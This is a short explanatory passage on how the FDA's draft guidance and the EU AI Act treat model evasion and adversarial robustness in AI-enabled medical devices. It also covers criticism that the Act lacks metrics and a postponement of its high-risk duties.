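In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It lists model evasion as one of the security threats to AI-enabled medical devices. In model evasion, someone alters an input to make a model misclassify it. FDA guidance makes recommendations that aren't legally binding.

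The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that security measures must address where appropriate. But Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act sets no metrics or thresholds. A maker could therefore test the same device against random noise, a standard image attack or an adaptive attacker and get very different results.

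Tamponi and colleagues want standards for particular uses that state which aspects of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. When they wrote, the only adopted European standard on AI robustness gave just an overview of methods for neural networks. Makers and standards bodies have some time to fill in the details. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
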